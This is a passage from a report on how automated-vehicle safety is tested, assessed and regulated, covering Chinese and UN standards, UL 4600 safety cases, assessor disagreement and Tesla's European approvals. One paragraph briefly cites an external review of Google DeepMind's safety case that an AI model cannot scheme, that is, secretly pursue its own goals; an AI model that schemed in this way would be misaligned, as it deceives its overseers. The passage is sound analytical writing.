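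These changes make comparison difficult. If Alder's shuttle passes the original test and Birch's passes a version with a smaller gap and an edited map, both have nominally passed the same test. The engineers also warn that a company could tamper with the results through the map, or accidentally give its vehicle an unfair advantage. Because the test equipment has limited speed and braking, none of the car-to-car tests had a high potential for severe injuries.

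The engineers conclude that simulation and road driving should be the main evidence, and that passing the original tests could create false confidence. They are right that a few track tests can't show that an ADS is safe, but a common test can still expose a weak system. A vehicle that slows early enough to avoid the emergency should get credit for doing so, provided it would behave the same way on a real street.

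Random traffic only partly prevents companies from training an ADS to pass a particular test. In the Driving Intelligence Test, other vehicles behave differently on every lap, so a company can't prepare for a fixed sequence of events. But the simulator is open source, so a company can train its ADS there as much as it likes. This is harmless if the simulated traffic is realistic, because the ADS learns to drive better, but it may instead learn the habits of the simulated drivers. A tester could reduce that risk by publishing the method while keeping some maps, driver models and track cases secret. The tester would also need to repeat the test after major software updates, since an old result may not apply to the new version.

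### China's mandatory standard

China will make independent testing compulsory. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety documents, and third-party tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Manufacturers must also run simulation, track and road tests themselves during development, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*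 (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a 17-page appendix specifies what the safety documents must contain.

The standard specifies some behaviour precisely enough to test. If the person responsible for taking over from a level 3 system fails to do so, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside, or at least within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. But the overall benchmark is again a competent, attentive human driver, and none of these accounts includes a maximum crash rate. The third-party tests follow companion standards, so how consistent the results are will depend largely on how precisely those standards define the scenarios and pass conditions.

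*Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a voluntary Chinese track-test standard that includes both test methods and pass conditions. The city of Beijing has drafted its own track test for passenger cars, covering traffic signals, pedestrians, surrounding vehicles and emergency manoeuvres. Units of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide helped to draft it, and the Beijing Municipal Government's drafting note lists comparable results as one of the test's aims.

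A mandatory test of compliance with traffic rules may follow. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide compiled with the help of language models, reports that a draft went out for public comment in September 2026. A proposed law would require vehicles to pass such a test at a qualified institution before a company could produce or import them.

The same guide describes a rule in the city of Jiangmen that shows the limits of a fixed threshold. Before a vehicle can begin demonstration service, it generally needs at least 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated road testing without a disqualifying violation or an at-fault crash. At an average of 20 km/h, 1,000 km takes 50 hours, so a company that counts distance needs only about a fifth of the testing time of one that counts hours. The distance is also too short to show much about how often a vehicle crashes. A vehicle that crashed 100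 times as often as Michigan's human drivers would still have an 83% chance of driving 1,000 km without a crash.

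## How assessors judge a company's safety case

Alder and Birch each arrange their list of hazards, target and test results into a safety case, and an assessor decides whether it is convincing. Two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same safety case.

### A small safety case

A safety case contains claims, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. Companies often draw the argument as a tree, for example in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols. A broad claim at the top, such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route", rests on narrower claims, and the lowest claims rest on evidence. This invented fragment shows one of the lowest claims in Birch's safety case:

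| Part | What Birch wrote | What assessors could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle stops for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van | How much doubt is tolerable |
| Argument | The sensors detect people as soon as they appear, and the brakes can stop the shuttle in the remaining distance | Whether the argument is complete |
| Evidence | 100 track runs with an adult-sized dummy and no collision | Whether the evidence supports the claim |

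The argument leaves out the planning software, which has to trigger braking once the sensors have detected someone. One assessor might call this a gap, while another might consider it covered because the shuttle couldn't have stopped on the track unless the software had worked. They would disagree about whether the omission is a "defeater", which is safety engineers' term for a specific reason to doubt an argument.

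They could also disagree about whether the tests need a child-sized dummy. The first assessor wants one because a child is harder to see behind a van than an adult. The second thinks an adult-sized dummy is enough for a university campus, where children are rare.

Finally, 100 clean runs leave some doubt. A shuttle that hit one in every 100 such pedestrians would still have a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision. The first assessor wants 299 runs, which would reduce that chance to 5%. The second accepts 100 because Birch's simulations agree with the test results.

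Reviewers may not reach these questions. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating such reviews, they sometimes have to search through a company's documents to reconstruct its argument. Safety case authors may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. These difficulties can lead reviewers to focus on presentation and neglect the argument. If Birch's diagrams are tidier than Alder's, Birch might get an easier review with the same evidence.

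### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is meant to make safety cases more complete. The version that UL, an American standards organisation, published in 2020 has 281 pages, most of them filled with things to consider. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives the examples of lightning striking a moving vehicle and the need to detect black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Each clause sets a requirement and lists "prompt elements", which the standard grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended.

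A company can leave out topics that don't apply to its vehicle. Birch, which operates only in dry daylight, could reasonably leave out driving on snow. Leaving out rain would be harder to justify, because a shower can start during a trip. An assessor therefore has to judge the company's reasons for each omission as well as the topics it covered.

UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no benchmark for road tests, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. Alder could aim for one death in ten million hours and Birch for one in a million, and both safety cases could conform. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), also describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams are expected to add topics of their own.

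To establish conformance to ANSI/UL 4600, a company needs both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, experts from the development team judge the technical substance, while the independent assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that its parts can be traced to each other. The assessor must be independent of the developers but can work for the same company.

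Under this division of work, Birch's own experts would mostly decide whether 100 track runs are enough, because that is a technical question. The independent assessor would confirm that the claim has evidence attached, but might not question the number of runs. Two independent assessors could therefore agree that a safety case conforms without either judging how strong its evidence is.

The public learns little from the result. The assessment report states how far the company has met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains, and the company doesn't have to publish the report.

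These accounts of the procedure date from 2020 and 2021, and some details may have changed. The second edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) revised the assessment requirements and renamed the "self-audit" a "self-assessment".

### ISO/TS 5083 and building the argument early

UL 4600 concentrates on the safety case, while ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, also covers design and testing. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL4600 & ISO5083* (2026), ISO/TS 5083 offers a framework that can align with both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its material on fallback manoeuvres, which a vehicle performs when it can't continue normally, can help engineers identify further hazards. The paper treats UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as complementary sources of claims, from the definition of the driving function to its validation.

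A company can therefore use both frameworks, but its choice of main framework may affect how it organises its safety case. Alder might organise its argument by stages of development, and Birch by UL 4600's topics. An assessor would then find the same brake test under different claims and need to match the two structures before comparing the safety cases.

In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) focus more on when a company writes its argument. In their experience, the car industry often leaves the argument until the end of a project, when engineers assemble the documents that other standards require. They cite a warning that engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. Birch, for instance, might write a claim about adult pedestrians because it owns an adult dummy. According to the same warning, this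 bias has contributed to severe incidents in aviation and elsewhere.

Their alternative is a life cycle for the argument, which they derived from requirements in earlier research and from experts. The argument must evolve during design, mature through revisions, and stay under review once the vehicles are on the road. They build on three stages described by the safety researcher Tim Kelly:

1. A preliminary argument follows the review of the system's requirements.
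2. An interim argument follows the initial design and early validation.
3. An operational argument, with complete evidence, comes before the vehicle enters service.

Saved versions of the argument could help an assessor. If Birch's preliminary argument covered all pedestrians and its operational argument covers only adults, the assessor can ask whether a test with a child dummy failed between the two versions. However, Loba and colleagues demonstrate their method on only one example, a vehicle's response to leaving its ODD, and one example isn't enough to tell whether assessors would agree more often. The method also doesn't determine how much evidence is enough.

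### How often reviewers agree

Published figures on how often independent reviewers of the same safety case agree are hard to find, for vehicles and for other safety-critical systems. The closest recent measurement comes from computer security. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a written scoring guide to rate the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 instances across two software snapshots.

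The assessors gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60%), and their scores were at most one level apart in 29. Much of this closeness could be due to chance, because two people choosing among four levels at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. The study also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much partial credit was given for near misses. This is moderate to substantial agreement, but a one-level difference can still reverse a verdict if the pass mark lies between the two scores.

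Assessors disagreed mostly when a document described a control but the software contained no separate item they could inspect. For example, a project's documentation might mention scanning for vulnerabilities when nothing forced developers to run the scan. Safety cases can have the same weakness. Birch's might describe a procedure for withdrawing shuttles when it rains but include no records of staff using it. One assessor would give credit for the written procedure, while another would wait for the records.

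The assessors in the study probably agreed more than they would have when reviewing a whole safety case, because they had a scoring guide and judged one control at a time. They didn't have to decide whether 30 scores added up to an acceptable system. With only two assessors, the result could also reflect how those two people happened to think.

*Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) presents a case study in which reviews between parties with conflicting interests replaced an outside assessor. The service's operator reviewed the developer's assurance case, because a badly built system would make the operator's own work harder. This review led to ten revisions. The operator refused to accept missing evidence, and its requests often came close to exceeding what the developer could supply. The system's owner often had to settle these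 conflicts, and the researchers doubted that the two sides would have agreed without the owner.

The review of the operator's own case led to only two revisions. The service's users had a similar conflict of interest with the operator but couldn't identify any weakness in how it ran the service. The researchers attribute the difference to expertise, so reviewers need to know where to look for faults as well as have an incentive to find them.

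Neither study shows how often assessors would disagree about a driverless shuttle. An authority could find out by giving one safety case, with confidential details removed, to several qualified teams and comparing the verdicts they reached before talking to each other. The authority would also need to add some flaws to the case deliberately, since the teams could agree on a verdict and all miss the same problem.

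### What Waymo, Aurora and Uber disclosed

Companies differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal and how closely they commit to published standards. Waymo has released the most detail about its decisions. Waymo (2020) explained that the company learns from widely accepted engineering processes but adapts them to vehicles without a driver. It described UL 4600 as "explicitly non-prescriptive" about design processes and safety methods, and did not commit to conforming to it.

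*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a later paper by Waymo staff (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version of its ADS is ready. One compares the ADS with a reference driver in conflicts that other road users start. Another uses target rates for vehicles that stop improperly or get stranded. The paper contains no numerical targets, and it allows other companies to depart from the criteria if they can justify doing so.

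Waymo's decision-makers also look at numerical and qualitative results together instead of combining the criteria into a single score, because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total unachievable at present. Two safety boards could therefore disagree about the same twelve results, for instance if the shuttle avoided collisions well but often blocked traffic.

Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has also audited its safety case programme. TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims, finding evidence and managing the whole process, then interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that the programme follows guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) and satisfies ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. The announcement covers how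 Waymo manages its safety case, but does not report a judgement by TÜV SÜD on whether the risk from the taxis is acceptable or mention conformance with UL 4600.

The AVSC is an industry body. AutoVision News (2023) listed Waymo, Aurora and Uber among its core members, so Waymo belonged to the group that sets the guidance for Waymo's audit. Developers also helped write UL 4600, but its voting panel included the Center for Auto Safety, an insurer and the US Department of Transportation. A broader panel makes it less likely that the requirements only describe what developers already do.

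Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the structure and topics of its safety case. It uses existing standards in its development work and treats how a developer implements them as a possible basis for a claim. An assessor can ask for the evidence behind that claim, so the standard's role is easier to see than it would be from a general statement of consistency with the standard.

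Uber's self-driving unit released its safety case framework in 2019 under a licence that let others reuse it. *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (Kenner, 2019), a presentation for the unit, listed "Inconsistent Approaches to Safety" among the industry's challenges. Because the framework was public, Taguchi and Ishikawa (2021), who did not work for the company, could evaluate it against the standard in *Experimental Conformance Evaluation on UBER ATG Safety Case Framework with ANSI/UL 4600*. An outside review can find missing topics, but it can't establish whether the claims are true unless the company also shares its evidence.

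### Self-assessment and the case for flexibility

Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, objects to companies that claim to follow the "spirit" of a standard without naming the parts they can't follow. ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 already let companies skip what doesn't apply, so he sees little reason for a responsible company not to conform. If a company's internal rules are better than the published ones, as some claim, meeting the published ones should be easy. Outsiders can't check the claim because they can't see the internal rules.

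Koopman also argues that safety doesn't last without independent checks, and that car makers have resisted even standards that let the checker be a company employee. He suspects that some companies want room to cut corners, though he accepts that their lawyers may just be avoiding commitments that nobody requires. He has an interest in the matter, since he helped write UL 4600 and was chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, the company that developed the standard with UL.

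Waymo argues for flexibility partly on technical grounds, though it also has an obvious commercial interest in keeping that flexibility. It reviewed the available methods in 2020 and found that none was sufficient alone. Favarò and colleagues add that suitable criteria may depend on a company's size and how much data it has from earlier releases. They accept that the industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but want them to agree first on which measurements to use.

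Waymo and Koopman are mostly defending different things. Waymo's argument is persuasive for numerical limits, because a badly chosen limit can favour the wrong vehicle, as the driver models in UN Regulation 157 showed. Koopman has the stronger argument on disclosure, because a company can choose its own methods and still disclose where it departs from a standard. If Birch published a list of the UL 4600 clauses it didn't follow, with a reason for each, it would reveal little about its software, and an assessor could ask why Alder had managed to follow the same clauses.

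### Who pays the assessor, and who is qualified

The company usually pays the assessor of its safety case. Under UL 4600, the assessor can be an employee on salary or an outside firm that charges a fee. Waymo did not disclose in its announcement who paid TÜV SÜD. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for independent safety assessors in Britain, calls the organisation under assessment the "client". Under this guidance, assessors should minimise disruption and delay to the client's project while treating safety as the top priority.

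Companies can choose an assessor whose past judgements they liked, which could increase the variation between verdicts. If Alder hires the assessor who wants 299 track runs and Birch hires the one who accepts 100, Birch gets an easier review. The stricter assessor may also lose future work. None of these documents measures how often this happens, but the incentive exists even if everyone is honest.

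The British guidance includes some protections for an assessor who has started work. The client may comment on a report before the assessor finishes it, but may not veto it or require changes. The assessor can take a serious concern to someone more senior than the usual contact, and must justify the verdict with argument and evidence, just as the company must. These rules don't prevent a company from shopping around before it hires an assessor. An authority could prevent that by choosing the assessor from an approved list and billing the company.

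Under the guidance, assessors must also show that they understand the technology, the place where the system will operate, and the kinds of argument and evidence used in such a safety case. They should bring in specialists for anything they don't understand. Otherwise, an expert in brake electronics might approve Birch's sensor tests because nothing looked wrong to them.

Under the guidance, assessors also choose how many branches of the argument to examine and how far down each to go. They should be more thorough when the system could do great harm or when the safety case is likely to contain mistakes. New technology and inexperienced teams make mistakes more likely, although very experienced teams may become complacent.

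Assessors must not base the depth of their review on the risk that the company claims. If Birch wrongly calculated that its shuttle was almost harmless, an assessor who trusted the figure would do a light review and might miss the error. Two assessors who followed the guidance could still choose different depths, so their reports should state which branches of the safety case they examined and where they stopped.

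Perhaps few people have all this experience. Zenzic, a UK body for self-driving vehicles, produced a guide to reviewing safety cases for road trials (Zenzic, 2021). One contributor, Chris Fordham of the consultancy TRL, had written safety cases, independently reviewed others and contributed to industry guidance. Such broad experience is valuable, and people who help write the guidance are likely to interpret it in similar ways. But if the same few people write safety cases, review them and set the rules for them, they may also overlook the same problems.

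### Templates, review criteria and second reviews

A template gives companies a common argument to start from. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) offers one for autonomous vehicles. Wagner and Carlan, of Edge Case Research, developed it because it is difficult to build a safety case for a complex vehicle under several standards at once. If Alder and Birch both used the template, an assessor could compare their claims about pedestrians and would notice if either company had left out part of the argument. The companies would still choose their own evidence. A template may also encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking, which is the "checklist" mentality that Loba and colleagues want to avoid.

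Published review criteria are written for the assessor rather than the company making the safety case. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025) gives principles, criteria and examples for finding gaps and judging uncertainty, and is meant to make assessments "repeatable". *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method from Waymo, in which the assessor examines the evidence for each claim in turn. Part of the assessment is procedural support, which concerns the company's formal processes. Criteria like these should help with disputes such as whether a written rain procedure counts as evidence without records of its use. They are less likely to reveal a missing claim, because a reviewer who scores each claim separately can give every one full marks even if the safety case never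 addresses the planning software.

A second reviewer may notice what the first one missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was unable to scheme, or secretly pursue goals of its own. Two reviewers each searched a separate branch of the argument for defeaters, or reasons it might fail, and then criticised each other's work. The wider review found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, and missing explanations of why the narrower claims were enough to support a broader one. Because the two reviewers started with different branches, the results don't show how often they would have found the same flaws independently.

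Two teams that each reviewed Birch's entire safety case could measure this and estimate how many flaws both had missed. Suppose one team found 20 flaws and the other found 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it may have found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and some are hard for anyone to find.

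Cost is the main obstacle to using a second team, and Khastgir and colleagues considered one impractical for hazard analysis. But a second team could review only the claims that matter most for safety. The British guidance allows more thorough checks on the parts of a system that could cause the most harm, so Birch could pay for a second review of its claims about pedestrians and cyclists and have a single assessor check lower-risk features such as door chimes.

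## How regulators try to align readings of the same rule

A second reviewer can catch one assessor's mistake, but authorities in two countries can still interpret the same regulation differently. Suppose Alder seeks approval for its shuttle in one country under UN Regulation 185, once that is in force, and Birch seeks approval for its shuttle in another. If Birch's authority asks for less evidence, Birch could still sell its shuttle in Alder's home market under mutual recognition.

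Under the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind the UN regulations, a country can object to Regulation 185 or announce that it won't apply the regulation from the date it enters into force, according to the notice the United Nations circulated with the draft.

A country that receives an approval may lack the expertise to question it. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also covered authorities in the receiving country. The United Kingdom replied that it covered only the authority granting the approval, according to session reports published with the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle regulation forum. On the British reading, a country could have to accept Birch's shuttle without employing anyone who could assess its safety case.

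UNECE also has a procedure for authorities that interpret a regulation differently. If the difference is discovered after an approval, the authorities first try to agree, and each reviews how the vehicle was tested and approved. An authority that acknowledges an error must act on it. The procedure also provides for arbitration under Article 10 of the treaty. The procedure depends on somebody noticing the difference, which is easy with a brake test and much harder with a safety case that only one authority has seen.

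### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

Europe's most visible recent regulatory split is over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving, which national authorities have responded to very differently. It is a driver assistance system rather than an ADS because a human must supervise it, but it still reaches the market through type approval.

The Dutch authority, RDW, gave the system preliminary approval in April 2026. By early October, seven other countries, including Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic, had granted national approvals, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the number was nearly a dozen by late November, and that Italy was the most populous country to begin a rollout. More than half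 of the EU's 27 countries had still not approved the system.

EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the population. The responsible committee of member states has met twice without voting. It next meets on 15 December 2026 and may vote then, according to *Q&A* (2026) by ETSC, a European road safety group. In October, Germany's transport minister backed fast EU-wide approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). Germany's support matters for the population threshold because nearly a fifth of EU residents live there.

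These countries may accept the Dutch reading of the rules and be delaying for other reasons. Some may want better evidence. The News International describes a Reuters investigation that found weaker evidence for the system than Tesla claims, and researchers have questioned the data on crash reduction. Other governments may be waiting to see how the early rollouts go. The committee could show which explanation applies by publishing each country's reasons and the clause it relies on.

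Tesla's speed margin in Europe shows how much room the rules left. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla's system could exceed the speed limit by up to 50% until RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the cut lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², the car then needs about 15 metres to stop instead of 27, not counting reaction time. The same authority apparently found both margins acceptable in the same year, so two authorities might well disagree about them.

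### The EU's interpretation document

For fully automated vehicles, the EU has tried to prevent such differences in interpretation by explaining its regulation in advance. The abstract of the interpretation document by Ciuffo and colleagues calls the EU's framework for these vehicles "complete and unambiguous", which is hard to reconcile with the about 86 pages of explanation that follow. The introduction states a more modest aim, which is for manufacturers, technical services and approval authorities to read the regulation in the same way.

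A group of experts on automated and connected vehicles who advise the European Commission provided the document's content. Seven editors moderated the discussions and wrote up the conclusions. Four of them worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, one at its industry department and two at a private company. The document doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and the regulation prevails wherever the document conflicts with it.

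Its main tool is the "acceptable means of compliance", a method that the experts presume satisfies the regulation. If Alder uses one, its authority has a good reason to accept the result. Birch can use another method, but it has to persuade its authority that this works too. This should make authorities more consistent in what they accept, but it does much less for consistency in what they refuse, because the list of acceptable means isn't exhaustive and an authority can still approve something weaker.

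The guidance is most useful on small practical questions, such as when a reporting period starts. The regulation requires manufacturers to report certain safety problems within one month. Suppose a sensor problem first appears on 1 March and the company learns of it on 20 March. Alder might count from the first date and Birch from the second. The guidance starts the month when the manufacturer learns of the problem, so both have until 20 April. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also find the root cause within that month, which gives authorities a common idea of what a complete report contains.

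Elsewhere the guidance describes a range without setting a cutoff. A company must consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations when it creates test scenarios. The guidance explains that braking by other vehicles can be expected, unreasonable but somewhat likely, or extremely unlikely. Its example of extremely unlikely braking is a car that cuts in and brakes fully on a clear, fast road. This gives Alder and Birch an extreme case, but they still don't know how hard a car ahead must brake before they can leave the case out.

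Most of the performance requirements got no guidance at all in the 2024 edition. They come under twelve headings, and the document explains only one, functional and operational safety, which includes paragraph 7.1.1 on acceptance criteria. These are the other eleven:

- normal driving, emergencies, the limits of the ODD, and failures
- stopping safely when the system can't continue, and interaction with people
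- cybersecurity and software updates, and data recording
- manual driving, the operating manual, and periodic roadworthiness tests

The paragraph on auditors' competence got none either, although it would have been a good place to start, since every other judgement depends on their competence.

Some of these gaps do little harm, since a limit on acceleration, for example, needs no interpretation. The experts deliberately began with the regulation's most unfamiliar parts and planned to cover more as authorities gained experience. But an instruction such as handling an emergency safely can be as open to interpretation as an acceptance criterion, and authorities had no guidance on such instructions beyond the regulation itself.

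### What the two UN texts require

The UN forum adopted Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 on 24 June 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes them as the first global framework for driving automation at levels 3, 4 and 5. Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, while countries such as Canada must write Global Technical Regulation 26 into domestic law before it applies there.

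Both texts set much the same requirements for manufacturers. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, which covers the company's processes for managing safety from design to the end of the vehicle's life, and an auditor must check that system. The manufacturer must also test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on roads, show that its test tools are credible, and write a safety case. After launch, it must monitor the vehicles and report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls critical and significant occurrences. Each vehicle also needs a recorder for safety-relevant data.

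A few rules are fairly clear. For example, Bennett Jones explains that an ADS can't rely on software that keeps modifying itself through real-time learning. Most of the others set which documents an authority receives. Alder's authority and Birch's will each get an audited management system and a safety case, and each will decide whether both are good enough.

Authorities also have to decide how far to trust each other's audits. A similar question has already caused an argument over the UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates. One proposal would have required the same authority to issue both a company's management certificates and its vehicle approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN regulatory documents, three industry associations objected that a company dealing with several authorities would need two or three approvals of the same management system. They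 preferred to let authorities agree to use each other's certificates.

The complaint that repeated audits waste work is fair. But if three authorities independently audited the same management system, their reports would show how often authorities agree, a benefit nobody seems to have claimed.

The UK and its approval agency have raised another way to avoid repeated assessments. An authority could approve an ADS as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. If Alder and Birch both bought their ADS from one supplier, a single audit could cover much of both shuttles, leaving fewer judgements on which two authorities could differ. According to the British paper, however, some requirements are hard to split between the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer, one company might withhold information from the other, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible. The ADS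 would still need validation in each vehicle, because software that stops a light shuttle in time may stop a heavy one too late.

### The UN guidance document

The UN forum's draft Guidance and Interpretation Document sets passages of the regulations beside explanations and examples. Its stated purpose is to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies interpret the requirements, choose evidence and apply the rules in the same way (UNECE, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

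Drafting has been quick by UN standards. At a meeting in Brussels in July 2026, the drafters dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes, including those on the competent and careful driver. Some countries wanted to finish earlier, while others worried that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The latest version listed on GlobalAutoRegs is dated 13 November, and the forum may adopt the official version in March 2027.

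Regulation 185 could enter into force in late January 2027, so authorities may have to work without adopted guidance for its first weeks. They will probably use the draft. That should do little harm if they all use the same version, but the draft has changed several times in 2026, and a company might quote whichever version suits it. An authority could avoid this problem by stating in each approval which version it used.

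The forum has also created a workshop to help countries apply the two regulations uniformly. It first met on 15 October 2026 and can run until November 2028. Participants can send in questions, compare experience and propose amendments. Canada, France and Japan chair the workshop, and its secretaries come from the carmakers' association OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents testing and inspection companies.

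Its published terms of reference, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, give it no power to overrule an authority. Its value will depend on whether authorities bring it real cases. An authority that is unsure about Birch's evidence has a reason to ask, but one that confidently approves weak evidence won't see a need to. The industry's role is useful because manufacturers deal with many authorities and will quickly notice when one is stricter than the rest. That role also needs watching, because manufacturers have little reason to report an authority that is more lenient.

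### Requirements without matching checks

Guidance can't fix every problem in the text it explains. In September 2026 the UK submitted a paper comparing the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 with section 8, which covers how to assess them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the paper found requirements with no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. Other provisions didn't correspond directly, or described what seemed to be the same thing in different words.

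Each kind of mismatch could lead two authorities to disagree. In a hypothetical case, the regulation requires a shuttle to warn its passengers before braking hard but has no provision for checking this. Alder's authority might design its own test and fail the shuttle, while Birch's might work through section 8 and never check the warnings. With the reverse mismatch, an authority might ask for evidence that the company had no duty to produce. Birch could refuse to supply it, and both sides could cite the regulation to support their positions.

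The UK asked whether the drafters should keep section 8, align it with the requirements, simplify it, move its contents or remove it. Removing it would end the contradictions but leave every authority to devise its own checks. Aligning it with the requirements would take longer but do more for consistency, because each requirement would come with at least an outline of how to assess it.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have found gaps in the rules on handing control back to a human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they argue that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. Suppose Alder's motorway system alerts the driver 30 seconds before its ODD ends, then asks the driver to take over with 10 seconds left. The driver has 30 seconds if the alert starts the handover, but only 10 if the request does. The group wants the regulation to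 specify that an advance alert doesn't start the handover.

They also noticed that readers could take another sentence to mean that the ADS must begin a handover whenever the user asks, even if the user is unfit to drive. They propose that a system that relies on a fallback user should begin only if it can tell that this person is available. Both problems were found before any authority had approved a vehicle under the regulation, when they are easiest to fix. A new working group will consider amendments and will first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026. It expects at least two rounds, with interim drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

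### When a performance problem becomes reportable

The drafters have disagreed about reporting. The UN rules require a manufacturer to report performance issues that constitute an unreasonable risk to safety, and in 2026 the drafters received two proposals for explaining what that means.

SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed the narrower reading. A deviation, degradation or limitation would count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed an unreasonable risk within the ODD. The warning signs listed in the guidance would be factors to consider, not risks in themselves.

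The other proposal, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, would also cover problems caused by events "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation", even without a finding of unreasonable risk. But it would delete two of the listed warning signs, which are reduced safety margins and exceeding the overall limits on hazard exposure. It would also replace "suggests" with "could suggest".

In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, each predict that its shuttles will detect a pedestrian too late 10 times in 100,000 hours. During an autumn of low sun, each fleet drives 100,000 hours and records 30 late detections, none of which hurts anyone. Both companies estimate that one late detection in 1,000 causes a serious injury, and they accept one serious injury per million hours.

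| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Late detections per 100,000 hours | 10 | 30 |
| Estimated serious injuries per million hours | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Accepted limit | 1 | 1 |

Alder follows SAE's reading. Its estimated injury rate has tripled but is still well within the limit, so it doesn't report the increase. Birch follows the other reading. If the true rate were still 10, the chance of seeing 30 or more would be less than one in a million, so the increase is clearly beyond expected variability and Birch reports it. The authority learns about the problem with low sun from only one company, although both companies' shuttles have it.

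SAE's reading is closer to the regulation's wording and spares authorities many minor reports. But it makes reporting depend on each company's acceptance criterion. If Alder had set a stricter limit of 0.2 serious injuries per million hours, it would have had to report, and an authority that only counted reports might have wrongly concluded that the more cautious company was more dangerous.

The broader reading gives earlier warning, but "expected variability" needs a definition too. If Birch had driven only 10,000 hours, it would have predicted one late detection. The probability of seeing three or more by chance would then be about 8%, and careful statisticians could disagree about whether that is unusual. The broader reading would still be better for a new technology, provided the guidance specified a confidence level and a minimum number of hours, because a report is not a finding of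 fault and an authority can learn from patterns across companies that no single company could see.

A common set of warning indicators would help regulators align readings of the same rule. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on such indicators that used the American SHRP2 recordings of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883, meaning that given one crash and one piece of normal driving, it would pick out the crash about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. The drivers were all human, so the indicators may work less well for an ADS, which might keep a safe distance and still fail to see a cyclist.

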